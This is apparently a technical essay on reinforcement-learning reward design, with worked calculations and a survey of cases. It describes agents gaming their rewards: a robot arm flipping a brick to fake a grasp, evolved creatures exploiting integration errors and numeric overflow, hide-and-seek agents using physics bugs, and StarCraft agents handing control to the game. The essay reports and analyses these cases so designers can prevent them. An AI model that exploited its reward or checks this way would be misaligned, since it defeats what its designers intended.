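*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) shows designers guarding against this. It trains an agent to move between street-level panoramas toward a goal, which counts as reached within 100 metres. The shaped version also gives early rewards within 200 metres, rising linearly from zero at 200 metres to the full goal reward at 100. If panoramas were 10 metres apart, a direct approach would collect 4.5 times the goal reward before arriving, so an agent that could collect early rewards repeatedly would have little reason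 to finish.

Each panorama gives a reward only once, and only when the agent is getting closer to the goal. The stated purpose is to stop the agent from harvesting early rewards around the goal. The number of panoramas is finite, so the early rewards can no longer grow without limit, but an agent on a longer route can still pass more panoramas and collect slightly more reward than on a shorter one. The paper therefore reports only the rewards for reaching goals, even for agents trained with shaping, so that detours cannot inflate the measure of success.

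Another remedy is to let the episode continue after success and give a higher reward at the goal than anywhere else. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) uses this design. The robot earns up to $w_1$ per step for forward speed while driving and up to $w_3$ per step for standing still in the final zone. It also earns a survival reward weighted by $w_2$ in both cases. This design favors a fast arrival without a separate time term. Because $w_3$ is larger than $w_1$ and the episode has a fixed length, each step saved on the way adds $w_3 - w_1$ to the undiscounted return.

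The forward-speed term depends on speed in the robot's own frame, so driving in circles can pay as much per step as driving toward the finish. What makes the finish better is the higher pay there, and discounting erodes that advantage with distance. Compared with driving around forever, arriving after $N$ steps is worth an extra

$$\gamma^N\,\frac{w_3 - w_1}{1-\gamma}$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, the value used to train the robot, this comes to $100\,(w_3 - w_1)$ at the edge of the final zone and about $4.9\,(w_3 - w_1)$ from 300 steps away. Finishing is still optimal if the route is safe, but a distant learner has only a weak incentive to discover this. *Autonomous Trail Racing* acknowledges the weakening and relies on the speed term to get the robot moving over long distances.

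### Ending the episode to stop the losses

When rewards are negative, an agent can increase its return by ending the episode early. Duan and colleagues' penalty of 100 for leaving the track was just enough to stop a cart-pole agent from driving off while its pole hung down. If a designer kept that penalty but replaced the cosine in the reward with a penalty equal to the squared pole angle, as in the reward that Xu and colleagues used, a hanging pole would incur a penalty of 9.87 per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted penalty for hanging through a full 500-step episode would be about 980, so the agent would do far better by leaving the track.

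Leaving can also beat a perfect swing-up, because the agent pays for every step that the pole spends low. Suppose that the swing-up costs about 9.87 per step until the pole is up, and nothing afterwards. If raising the pole takes $n$ steps longer than driving off the track, the extra cost at the moment of leaving is

$$9.87\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

This passes 100 when $n$ reaches 11. Unless the agent can raise the pole within about ten steps of the time it needs to reach the edge, its best policy is to drive off.

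If the swing-up takes 60 steps longer than leaving the track, it is optimal when the penalty for leaving is above about 447. But when the penalty is below about 980, leaving is still better than hanging for the rest of a long episode. An untrained agent has not yet found the swing-up, so it can compare only hanging and leaving, and it may learn to leave. An agent that drives off the track has therefore found the best policy if the penalty is 100, but is stuck in a local optimum if the penalty is 700.

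Moving the zero point of the reward can also remove the incentive to leave. Adding a constant $c$ to every step changes the return of an episode of $T$ steps by

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

so a positive $c$ favours long episodes and a negative $c$ favours short ones. Adding 1 to Duan and colleagues' cosine would give a hanging pole 0 per step and a balanced pole 2. Leaving the track would then save nothing, even with no charge at all.

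### Bonuses for staying alive

Many designers add such a constant on purpose. *CycleRL* (2026), which trains a controller for an autonomous bicycle, gives a constant positive reward for each step the bicycle remains operational, to encourage long-term stability and faster convergence. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its robot a reward of 10 per step for staying alive and at most 6 for being close to the goal.

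Among policies that never fall, the constant changes nothing. Its effect appears when progress carries a risk. Let the agent earn $a$ per step where it is and $b$ per step where it would like to be, and suppose that getting there is quick but ends in a fall, and no further reward, with probability $p$. The attempt is worthwhile when $(1-p)\,b > a$, or

$$p < 1 - \frac{a}{b}$$

Adding a survival bonus to both $a$ and $b$ brings their ratio closer to 1 and lowers the risk worth taking.

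The goal term in *Bicycle Acrobatics* is $6e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the goal, so it is close to zero a few metres away. If distances are in metres and the smaller terms are ignored, a robot receives 10.04 per step at 5 metres from the goal and 16 at the goal. Going all the way justifies a risk of falling of up to 37%. Going from 5 metres to 3 raises the reward only to 10.30, which justifies a risk of up to 2.5%. A learner that has so far managed only short advances could therefore learn to avoid moving because of the risk, even though the full journey would be worth it. If the survival weight were 100 instead of 10, even the full journey would justify a risk of only about 6%, and for many manoeuvres the optimal policy would be to stay put.

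In Parr's account of the circling bicycle, the designers added a reward for balancing, and the agent may circle because turning toward the goal risks a fall. Randløv and Alstrøm's own description instead blames a reward for progress toward the goal that had no matching penalty for riding away. Parr's mechanism is still sound, and a designer who saw only the circles could not tell which of the two had caused them. Adding a penalty for riding away would stop the circling only if the progress reward had caused it.

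Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, an article in the Danish magazine *Kvant*, describes an agent that learned to balance a bicycle with no survival bonus, only a punishment for falling. It fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. The punishment encourages the agent to stay up longer because discounting reduces the weight of later falls. Without discounting, a policy that falls after 900 seconds would score the same as one that falls after two.

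### Terminal states and time limits

The code that ends an episode also determines the value of ending it. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), a bicycle counts as fallen when it leans more than 12 degrees, and every action in the fallen state leads back to that state. This is a convenient way to write a terminal state, but for a reward-maximising agent the designer also has to decide what reward the fallen state gives.

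Suppose that a fall gives a reward of −1. If the agent receives this once and then 0 on every later step, the fall has a value of −1. If it receives −1 on every step that it remains down, the value is −100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A reward of 0 in the fallen state is better than riding if riding is penalized at each step, and worse if riding is rewarded. In the cart-pole example, continuing the penalty of 9.87 per step after the agent leaves the track would remove the reason to leave, because leaving would then be penalized at least as much as staying on it with the pole hanging.

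A time limit causes a different problem if the learning algorithm treats it as a true ending. Gymnasium stops a pendulum episode at step 200, even though a balanced rod would have stayed up. If the reward is 1 per step upright, the upright state then seems to be worth 87 at the start of the episode, 39 with 50 steps left, and 1 at the last step. The agent observes the angle and speed but not the clock, so it can't tell these cases apart. A learner that averages the values for a rod that balances throughout gets about 57, whereas the true value without a time limit is 100.

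A learner that treats a time limit as a true ending estimates values for a problem in which the episode ends at an unpredictable moment. It therefore gives too little weight to rewards that arrive late, such as those that follow a long swing-up. The intended optimum has not moved, and the learner is not in a local optimum of the designer's problem. Gymnasium reports true endings and time limits as separate signals, so the algorithm can add the discounted value of the final state when an episode stops only because of the time limit. If the deadline is part of the task, the designer should instead include the remaining time in the agent's observations.

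## Rewards that measure the wrong thing

A reward can also be wrong at a single moment, without any loop, delay or early ending, if its formula gives a high value to a state the designer would reject. This can happen because the formula measures something that usually accompanies success but can occur without it, omits something the designer took for granted, or gives its terms the wrong weights. The simulator that supplies the measurements can also be wrong.

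### Height, spin and other stand-ins

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. An episode lasts 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. Their full reward rises as the arm completes parts of the task:

| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
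| Reach | Fingers close to the first brick | up to 0.125 |
| Grasp | First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Carry | Brick held and moving toward the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Stack | Bricks stacked | 1 |

The grasp term treats a brick 3 cm above the table as being in the gripper. While designing the reward, Popov and colleagues calculated this term from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, identifies the reference point as the brick's bottom face. When the brick lies upside down, that face is a full brick's height above the table, even though the gripper isn't holding the brick.

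If the weights above already applied, stacking was still the best policy. Flipping could earn at most 0.25 per step, or 37.5 over an episode, whereas policies that reliably stacked the bricks earned over 100. So the arm was probably stuck in a local optimum. Popov and colleagues also trained grasping as a separate task, with a reward of 1 when the brick was above the table and 0 otherwise. With the wrong reference point, that task could have given the same reward for flipping as for lifting. The measurement error would then have affected the task reward itself, not just a shaping term as in the stacking task.

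This may explain why accounts of the case differ. Krakovna and colleagues use it to illustrate a badly specified final outcome. They say a fuller specification would require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Popov and colleagues instead describe a mistake in an intermediate reward, and their reward for the final outcome already required stacked bricks.

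*Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025) quantifies a similar mistake in a one-legged hopper learning a front flip. When the reward measured the angular velocity of the robot's base, the policy extended a folded knee and spun the base at 8.7 rad/s. The centroidal angular velocity, the rotation rate of the body as a whole, was only 4.8 rad/s. In flight, the robot cannot change its total angular momentum, but it can spin one part faster by swinging another part the opposite way.

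A reward for angular momentum did not encourage the policy to tuck the leg, because tucking makes the robot rotate faster without changing its momentum. When the reward measured centroidal velocity instead, the robot left the ground at 7.4 rad/s and then tucked its leg to reach 10.6 rad/s.

Older examples come from digital evolution, in which an algorithm breeds controllers, and often bodies, according to a score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects several from the researchers involved. Krcah wanted simulated creatures that jump, and scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell head first and swung the foot of the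 pole into the air, for scores nearly ten times higher. Krcah used no shaping; he gave each creature one score, for what he took to be the result he wanted.

### What the reward leaves out

The half-cheetah, a standard benchmark, is a two-legged robot that moves only in a vertical plane. *Introspective Experience Replay* (2022) gives its reward as

$$r = \dot x - 0.1\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

which is forward speed minus a charge for effort. There is no term for posture. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that the environment has no condition for ending an episode early either, so a cheetah that lands on its back can keep earning reward by moving forward.

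Irpan showed a half-cheetah policy that moved on its back instead of running. He guesses that random exploration first led the policy to fall forward, which earned more than standing still, and that a harder push then turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once the policy flipped every time, learning to move on its back was easier than learning to get up and run. Irpan calls this a poor local optimum and thinks such cases are much more common than reward hacking, which he defines as a clever solution that earns more than the intended one. *When to Ask for Help* (2022), which studies agents that can request a reset, is consistent with his account because it labels half-cheetah states on the back as irreversible.

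The missing posture term still matters, because the formula would score an upside-down gait as highly as an upright one that was equally fast and used the same effort. A sparser reward, given once at the end for distance covered, would rank policies the same way, apart from discounting, because forward speeds add up to distance.

*Direct then Diffuse* (2021) reports a similar case with a sparse reward. Its agent first learned a set of distinguishable movements and then trained on Walker2d, another two-legged robot in a vertical plane. The usual sparse version of the task gives a reward only if the robot is past a line and standing up. In the paper's version, the line was further away and the robot did not have to be standing, and it sometimes crawled past the line.

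The rule that ends an episode often enforces a requirement that the reward omits. Humanoid benchmarks commonly end an episode when the torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Batra and colleagues recall in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that they removed this rule in work published in 2024. Their humanoid immediately fell over and learned to glide on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. This counted as a discovery because they were looking for unusual gaits, but it would have shown a designer who wanted walking that the height rule was part of the specification.

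Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, hoped that varied terrain could replace some of this detail in the reward. They trained a walker, a quadruped and a humanoid mainly on forward speed, and argued that odd solutions suited to one setting would fail across hurdles, gaps and slopes. Their humanoid became known for running with its arms flailing. Its reward has a small penalty for torque but no term for arm posture, and terrain can discourage flailing only where it slows the robot down. The walker's reward kept explicit limits on torso height and angle, so the walker did not have to learn to stay upright from the terrain.

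Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, reports a recent case on a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall. For training on rough terrain he removed a penalty on twisting the waist, because the settings he had copied were for a robot that turns with its hips. The waist then stayed at its 45-degree limit on every step. Suppose that the waist angle $q$ has some small side effect $g(q)$ on the return. If $g$ keeps rising in one direction, the best angle is the one where the joint hits its stop. A penalty of $\mu(q-q_0)^2$ keeps the best angle inside the range as long as

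$$|g'(q)| < 2\mu\,(q_{\max}-q_0)$$

so even a light penalty can be enough when the side effect is small.

The training statistics did not reveal the problem. The twisted policy had a reward of 27.4 and a fall rate of 2.8%, against 25.7 and 5.3% for the corrected one. The two rewards are not strictly comparable because their formulas differ. The fall rates are closer to a success measure, but the twisted policy did better on those too. A success measure for this task would have had to include a posture test. All of Bora's results come from one training seed in simulation.

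Rewards designed for physical robots can have the same omissions. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a quadruped whose calves scraped the ground when it walked backwards, until its designers added penalties for thigh and calf contact. The paper gives no figures for the scraping. Earlier policies also hit a joint limit for a single time step, so the designers added a large penalty for that too.

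### When the weights favour the wrong behaviour

All the right terms can be present and still add up to the wrong preference. In the half-cheetah's formula, replace 0.1 with a weight $c$, and let $A$ be the average squared effort of a gait. Moving at speed $v$ then beats standing still only if

$$v > cA$$

With six joints and commands drawn evenly between −1 and 1, random commands have an average $A$ of 2. At the standard weight, the penalty is 0.2 per step, which a little forward progress offsets. At a weight of 1, the penalty is 2 per step, so an untrained policy can increase its reward by learning to stop. If the cheetah could run at 5 m/s with an $A$ of 3, running would give a net reward of 2 per step at a weight of 1, and standing still would be a local optimum. At a weight of 2, running would give −1 per step, and standing still would be optimal unless a more efficient gait exists.

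Positive terms can have the same effect. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) trains a four-legged robot to step on a series of targets, with extra rewards for keeping its feet on targets already reached, not slipping and moving smoothly. A robot that stays where it is can earn all three in full, so the designers added another term to prevent that.

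Changing the reward weights can also replace one wrong behaviour with another. *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) tried to make a robot with several rigid legs, modelled on TARS from the film *Interstellar*, roll like a wheel toward a target. The robot learned a twisting, frog-like hop when the reward for heading dominated, and rocked in place to maximise spin when the reward for angular velocity did. It learned to roll only after the designers also locked its outer joints at 90 degrees.

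The shape of a term can be at fault as well as its weight. Bora rewarded his humanoid for obeying a speed command with a Gaussian term, which for a command to stand still is

$$e^{-v^2/\sigma^2}$$

This curve is flat at its peak. If creeping forward makes balancing easier, and so adds $g$ to the reward for each metre per second, the speed that earns the most reward is about $g\sigma^2/2$, which is positive whenever $g$ is. Bora set $\sigma$ to 0.5 m/s, so the term still gave 85% of its maximum at 0.2 m/s, and the robot crept forward on every command to stand still. He added a penalty of $1.5\,|v|$, whose slope stays the same as the speed approaches zero, and the drift fell to 0.01–0.04 m/s.

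Reweighting did not help with another of Bora's tasks, lifting one leg by following a reference motion. The robot kept both feet on the ground, and its hip missed the target by 59 degrees. In the reference pose, the centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot that copied the pose would fall. Seven changes to the reward, starting states and exploration all failed. Bora then shifted the pose over the supporting foot and sent the corrected motion directly to the motors, and the raised foot stayed off the ground throughout.

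During the failed attempts, the training programme made the task harder on schedule because its measure of progress was an error averaged over all tracked joints and the whole motion. That average was 0.06 to 0.07 rad, well below the limit of 0.25, even though one hip was off by about 1 rad.

### Faults in the simulator

An agent can exploit even a correct reward if the simulator's physics is faulty. Lehman and colleagues describe creatures that Karl Sims evolved to swim, for work published in 1994. His simulator first used Euler's method, which moves each part forward by its current velocity and acceleration over a short time step. By rapidly twitching small body parts, some creatures gained energy from the numerical error and swam very fast.

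The Gymnasium pendulum can show how this works. Near the bottom, an undriven rod swings at a natural frequency $\omega$ with $\omega^2 = 15$. If a simulator with time step $h$ updates both angle and velocity from their old values, each step multiplies the energy of a small swing by

$$1 + \omega^2 h^2$$

With a 0.05-second step, explicit Euler integration multiplies the energy of a small swing by 1.0375 at each step. A rod released five degrees from the bottom would swing past horizontal after about eight seconds with the motor off, and any reward that penalised torque would favour waiting. Gymnasium's update order avoids this energy growth. The integration error grows with the square of the frequency, which is why Sims's creatures benefited from fast twitching.

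Contact between bodies is another weak point. In work by Cheney and colleagues on soft robots, which Lehman and colleagues also describe, the simulator used a longer time step for creatures made of fewer cells. Evolution reduced the number of cells until the step was so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The correcting force threw them back up, and the resulting vibration moved the creatures along the ground. Cheney's team raised the minimum size, increased damping on contact and changed how the time step was calculated.

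Arithmetic errors can make a reward measure the wrong thing. In 1997, Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that favoured low mechanical stress. Almost at once, some programs achieved near-perfect scores by applying a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero.

More recent agents have found faults in their simulators while pursuing simple goals. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2020 experiment whose designers gave one team of agents the goal of hiding and the other the goal of seeking. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the hiders' walls, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. The hiders learned to force ramps through the walls of the arena.

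In early experiments with battles in the video game StarCraft II, agents trained without any reward shaping. Their rewards rose, but they had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. Once they left it, the game's own program, which was fairly competent, took over and fought for them. The designers fixed the boundary. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the designers had added a penalty instead, the case would have counted as a flawed reward. Whether a failure is classed as a bad reward or a bad simulator therefore depends partly on which of the two the designer chooses to fix.

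### Would a reward for success alone have helped?

A designer can find the cause of unwanted behaviour by experiment. If the behaviour scores well only while the shaping terms are switched on, the shaping is at fault. If it also scores well on the task reward alone, the task reward doesn't define the task precisely enough. If it stops working in a more accurate simulator, the original simulator's physics is at fault.

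The table applies a similar test to the cases above. "Success alone" means a sparse reward for the stated goal, measured in the same simulator and omitting any requirement the designer overlooked.

| Case | Intended | Rewarded | What happened | Would success alone have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego arm, 2017 | Stack a brick | Height of its bottom face, as a sign of grasping | Flipped the brick | Yes, but the arm did not learn to stack |
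| Hopper, 2025 | Fast flip of the whole body | Spin of the base | Base spun much faster than the body | Probably, if success meant landing the flip |
| TARS-like robot, 2025 | Roll to a target | Mostly spin | Rocked in place | Yes |
| Stepping quadruped, 2025 | Step on targets | Targets, plus still and smooth feet | Designers had to rule out standing still | Yes |
| Creeping humanoid, 2026 | Stand still | Speed term that is flat near zero | Crept forward | Only with a tight speed limit |
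| Twisted humanoid, 2026 | Walk with a normal posture | Walking, with no waist term | Waist stayed at its limit | No |
| Half-cheetah, 2018 | Run on its feet | Forward speed minus effort | Moved on its back | No |
| Walker2d, 2021 | Walk to a place | Being past a line | Sometimes crawled there | No, the reward was already sparse |
| Evolved jumper | Jump | Height of the lowest block | Toppled and swung its foot up | No, the score was already for the result |
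| Evolved swimmers, 1994 | Swim | Speed through water | Gained energy from numerical error | No |
| Aircraft brake, 1997 | Stop gently | Low recorded stress | Overflowed the force to zero | No |
| StarCraft II agents, 2019 | Win by their own control | Battle results, with no shaping | Handed control to the game | No |

In the first four rows, shaping or other auxiliary terms rewarded the agent for something other than success, and a success-only reward would have removed that incentive. In the last seven rows, the unwanted behaviour would count as success unless the designer noticed the gap in the definition and wrote a stricter one. A designer who had noticed it could have corrected the dense reward too. Three of those seven cases had no shaping. These are cases that researchers thought worth reporting, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often each fault occurs, but the cases show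 that shaping is not the only cause.

The Lego result also shows that rewarding only success can prevent learning. When Popov and colleagues rewarded the arm only for stacked bricks, it failed to learn the task from ordinary starting positions, and it still failed when some episodes began with the brick already in the gripper. It succeeded in every run once episodes began at points along the path of a trained controller.

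## The case for rewarding only success

Popov and colleagues' arm could not learn to stack from a success reward until its episodes began partway through the task. Researchers who favour success-only rewards would blame the learning method and leave the reward alone. They argue that a designer can define success more easily than the way to reach it. Anyone can specify that a pendulum is up when its rod is within a few degrees of vertical and barely moving. To specify how it should get there, a designer must know that it first has to swing away from the top. A designer who overlooks this may penalise speed at the bottom, as Gymnasium's formula does.

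In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) argue for rewarding only success on practical grounds. Writing a shaped reward takes expertise in reinforcement learning and knowledge of the task, and it doesn't work when the designer has no idea what a good solution looks like. Zhang, Wetzel and colleagues (2019), in *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive*, add that a shaped reward typically depends on the true state of the system, which is hard to obtain on a real robot. They also argue that an agent rewarded only for the result may find solutions experts haven't thought of.

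### Before the first success

The price is that the agent has nothing to learn from until it succeeds by accident. On the Gymnasium pendulum, such accidents are rare. Suppose that the rod starts from hanging and an untrained policy picks each torque at random between −2 and 2 N m. One step of torque changes the rod's speed by at most 0.3 rad/s, and since each push is as likely to oppose the motion as to help it, most of the effect cancels. The average energy gain per step is one sixth of the variance of the speed change:

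$$\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{0.3^2}{3} = 0.005 \text{ J}$$

That comes to 1 joule over a 200-step episode, but the rod needs 9.3 joules to get within 30 degrees of upright. For small swings, the energy after many random pushes follows a roughly exponential distribution, so the chance of success is around one episode in ten thousand.

A policy that chooses at random between full torque in either direction adds three times as much energy, which raises the chance of success to a few per cent. Seyde and colleagues saw a similar effect on a cart-pole task with sparse rewards, where policies restricted to the two extremes learned faster than policies that could choose any force.

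The problem remains even when the controller has a model of the pendulum. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that simulate many candidate action sequences at each step, use the best ones to form a plan, carry out its first action and then plan again. The reward was 1 for each step within 0.1 rad (about 6 degrees) of upright, and every system started from hanging. With this reward alone, the controller failed on a single pendulum, a cart-pole and a double pendulum with each of four sampling methods. The sampled sequences hardly ever reached the target, so nearly all scored zero and the controller had no basis for choosing among them.

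Chung and colleagues then added a bonus for empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future state. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the state that follows. They approximate the final state as a linear function of the actions plus some noise, which gives

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{\Sigma_u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left|F\,\Sigma_u F^\top + \Sigma_\epsilon\right|$$

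where $F$ is the sensitivity of the final state to the actions, $\Sigma_u$ is the spread of the actions and $\Sigma_\epsilon$ is the noise. The upright position scores well because it is unstable. On the Gymnasium rod, a brief push at the top moves the angle about 3.6 times as far after half a second as the same push at the bottom. The bonus therefore favours the top even though its formula contains no target angle.

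The table gives the share of time each system spent in the target zone after the initial swing-up, averaged over ten runs. The first figure in each cell is for empowerment alone and the second is for empowerment plus the sparse reward.

| Sampling method | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shooting | 50%, 95% | 22%, 79% | 0%, 0% |
| Predictive sampling | 49%, 78% | 81%, 100% | 0%, 86% |
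| Cross-entropy method | 59%, 100% | 76%, 99% | 3%, 46% |
| Path integral control | 23%, 93% | 24%, 60% | 0%, 0% |

The empowerment term had a weight of only 0.0001 in the combined runs. When every candidate earns zero for the task, even a bonus that small determines which one ranks first. Once a candidate reaches the target, the task reward outweighs the bonus.

Chung and colleagues found the method very sensitive to how far ahead the controller plans, and planning further doesn't always help. They also say that a well-designed task objective can often solve hard problems with fewer samples. Empowerment has its own optimum, which may not be the task's goal. With no task reward, their one-legged hopper got up after a fall and settled into a crouch, which was more controllable than standing straight. The bonus happens to suit swing-up because the goal there is a highly controllable state.

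A small term can also do harm while the task reward is zero. If the designer subtracts $c\,a^2$ from the reward for an action $a$, then before the first success the whole reward is $-c\,a^2$, and for any positive $c$ the best policy the agent can find is to switch the motor off. Seyde and colleagues tested a large penalty, with $c$ at 0.5, so that using full force lost half the reward available from a successful step. Ordinary policies stopped exploring and ended with returns of zero. Policies restricted to full force received the same penalty whatever they did, so it gave them no reason to stop exploring, and they still learned the tasks. The experiment doesn't show how small a penalty must be to be harmless in practice. Multiplying the terms, as the Control Suite does, would avoid the problem.

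### Treating failures as successes at other goals

Hindsight experience replay gets a learning signal from failed attempts by changing the goal afterwards. It needs both a policy that takes the goal as an input and a rule for checking whether any given state meets any given goal.

Suppose the agent aims for upright but the rod gets only 40 degrees from hanging. The agent stores each step of the attempt with upright as the goal and a reward of −1. It then stores the same steps again with 40 degrees as the goal and recalculates the rewards, so the step that reached 40 degrees now counts as a success. The learning algorithm trains on both copies. Changing the goal afterward is valid because the original goal influenced which torques the agent chose, but not how the rod responded to them. The algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for another purpose. As the agent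 gets better at reaching 40 degrees, its attempts go higher, and so do the substituted goals.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried this on a toy task in which each action flips one bit in a row of $n$ and the goal is a random pattern. A standard algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits, or about 8,000 patterns. With relabelling, it solved the task with 50 bits, or about $10^{15}$ patterns.

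Hindsight Experience Replay trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. DDPG solved none of these tasks with the success reward alone, but with relabelling it solved all three almost perfectly. The best results came from replaying each step with four or eight substitute goals, taken from positions the object reached later in the same episode. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials, then in all five after retraining with noise added to its observations.

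The most-cited argument against shaping in the paper comes from a further test, which replaced the success reward with

$$r = \lambda\,|g-s|^p - |g-s'|^p$$

where $g$ is the target and $s$ and $s'$ are the object's positions before and after the step. No setting of $\lambda$ and $p$ that they tried solved any of the three tasks, with or without relabelling. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reducing the distance throughout an episode is a different objective from finishing within a set tolerance. The reward also penalises moving the box the wrong way, so an arm that can't yet control the box may learn not to touch it, which they saw in some runs.

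This is good evidence against simple distance rewards on these tasks, but weaker evidence against shaping in general. Popov and colleagues' more elaborate reward worked on a harder task. Andrychowicz and colleagues accept that every problem has some reward that would make it easy, but they say that finding it may take as much knowledge as programming the behaviour directly.

Relabelling also helps less when the real goal is far from anything the agent reaches. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal at random falls exponentially with its distance, so the agent may train entirely on failures and have to generalise from the nearby goals it did reach.

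### Starting near the goal

Andrychowicz and colleagues could not at first train any successful policy for pick-and-place, so they started half of the training episodes from a single recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

A reverse curriculum takes the idea further by starting training next to the goal and moving the start back as the policy improves. The first pendulum episodes would begin with the rod upright and still, so the agent would earn rewards immediately and learn to balance. Once it balanced reliably, episodes would begin progressively earlier on a path to the top, until they started with the rod hanging down.

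The starting states need the right speed as well as the right angle. The motor cannot lift a rod that is at rest 60 degrees from upright, but a rod rising through that angle at 3.9 rad/s has enough energy to coast to the top. Because the pendulum has no friction, a designer can find such states by letting the rod fall from upright and reversing its velocity at points along the way. The reward stays sparse, but the method needs at least one known success state and a way to start the system in each state the curriculum uses. Starting the system in a chosen state is easy in a simulator but often difficult on a real machine.

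### Separate rewards for exploration

Another approach gives the agent easily learned side tasks that are likely to lead to the main one. Riedmiller and colleagues introduced a version called scheduled auxiliary control in 2018. According to Zhang and colleagues, its side tasks included maximising touch-sensor readings and speed of movement, and the agent alternated between these and the main task. A side task for the pendulum might be to move the rod as fast as possible. An agent that learned this would swing the rod back and forth until it went over the top, and so collect its first rewards for being upright.

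Zhang and colleagues replaced the hand-picked side tasks with a general curiosity reward. Their agent has two policies, one trained only on the task reward and the other only on curiosity. Each episode has up to eight segments, and a scheduler picks one of the two policies at random to control each segment. Both policies learn from all the data, so curiosity changes the data the task policy learns from but not the return it maximises.

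They tested this in a maze with many rewards of 0.05 near the start and a single reward of 1 far away. The scheduled agent learned to reach the large reward in all three runs, while agents that added curiosity to the task reward often settled for the small ones.

A novelty bonus does get added to the task reward, but it fades. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, use

$$r^+(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

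where $n(s)$ counts the visits to states like $s$. Exact states almost never recur in a continuous system, so they multiply the state by a random matrix and keep only the signs of the results. Similar states usually get the same code and share a count. With their $\beta$ of 0.01, the bonus falls to 0.0001 after 10,000 visits. (Researchers have also recast novelty bonuses as shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged.)

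In Tang and colleagues' cart-pole swing-up task, which gave a reward of 1 whenever the cosine of the pole's angle exceeded 0.8, the learning algorithm failed completely without the bonus and reached the reward zone with it. The bonus's weight, $\beta$, still has to be chosen with care. On the Atari game Frostbite, the average score was 397 without a bonus and 7,849 with a $\beta$ of 0.2, but only 374 with a $\beta$ of 1.6, which made the bonus large enough to outweigh the game's own reward.

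Other researchers found sparse cart-pole swing-up easier than Tang and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues' agent learned it from images without any bonus, although bonuses sped up learning, and Seyde and colleagues' policies learned it as long as there was no action penalty. Both used algorithms that store past experience and reuse it, so a single lucky success can be used in many updates. The algorithm that Tang and colleagues used learns only from its latest batch of attempts. This probably explains part of the difference, though the tasks also differed.

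### Starting from a policy that sometimes succeeds

Demonstrations can get a learner past the first success before reinforcement learning begins. Robotics researchers now use them at scale to train vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes the usual two stages, pretraining on a large dataset and fine-tuning on demonstrations of particular tasks, and adds a third in which the model attempts the tasks and receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the standard way to improve such models beyond the quality of their demonstrations.

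Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, tested how well the binary reward works with few demonstrations. On a set of long manipulation tasks in simulation, a model fine-tuned on one demonstration per task succeeded 17.3% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.7%, above the 86.5% from fine-tuning on the full set of demonstrations.

Their algorithm makes a group of attempts at the same task and compares each result with the group's average. Successful attempts become more likely and failed ones less likely. When every attempt in a group has the same result, there is no difference to learn from. With eight attempts and a success rate of $p$, the probability of this is

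$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

The algorithm would waste about 22% of groups at a success rate of 17.3%, but more than 99.9% at the one-in-ten-thousand rate estimated for random torques on the pendulum. Even a weak pretrained policy therefore makes a binary reward usable.

The formula also gives 85% wasted groups at a success rate of 98%, so learning slows again once the policy is good. *PolicyTrim* (2026) identifies this problem and adds that a binary reward treats slow and quick successes the same. It adds a reward for saving steps. To get more information from failures, *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards progress, using the successful attempts in the same batch as a reference. Both methods start with a success test and add detail to the reward.

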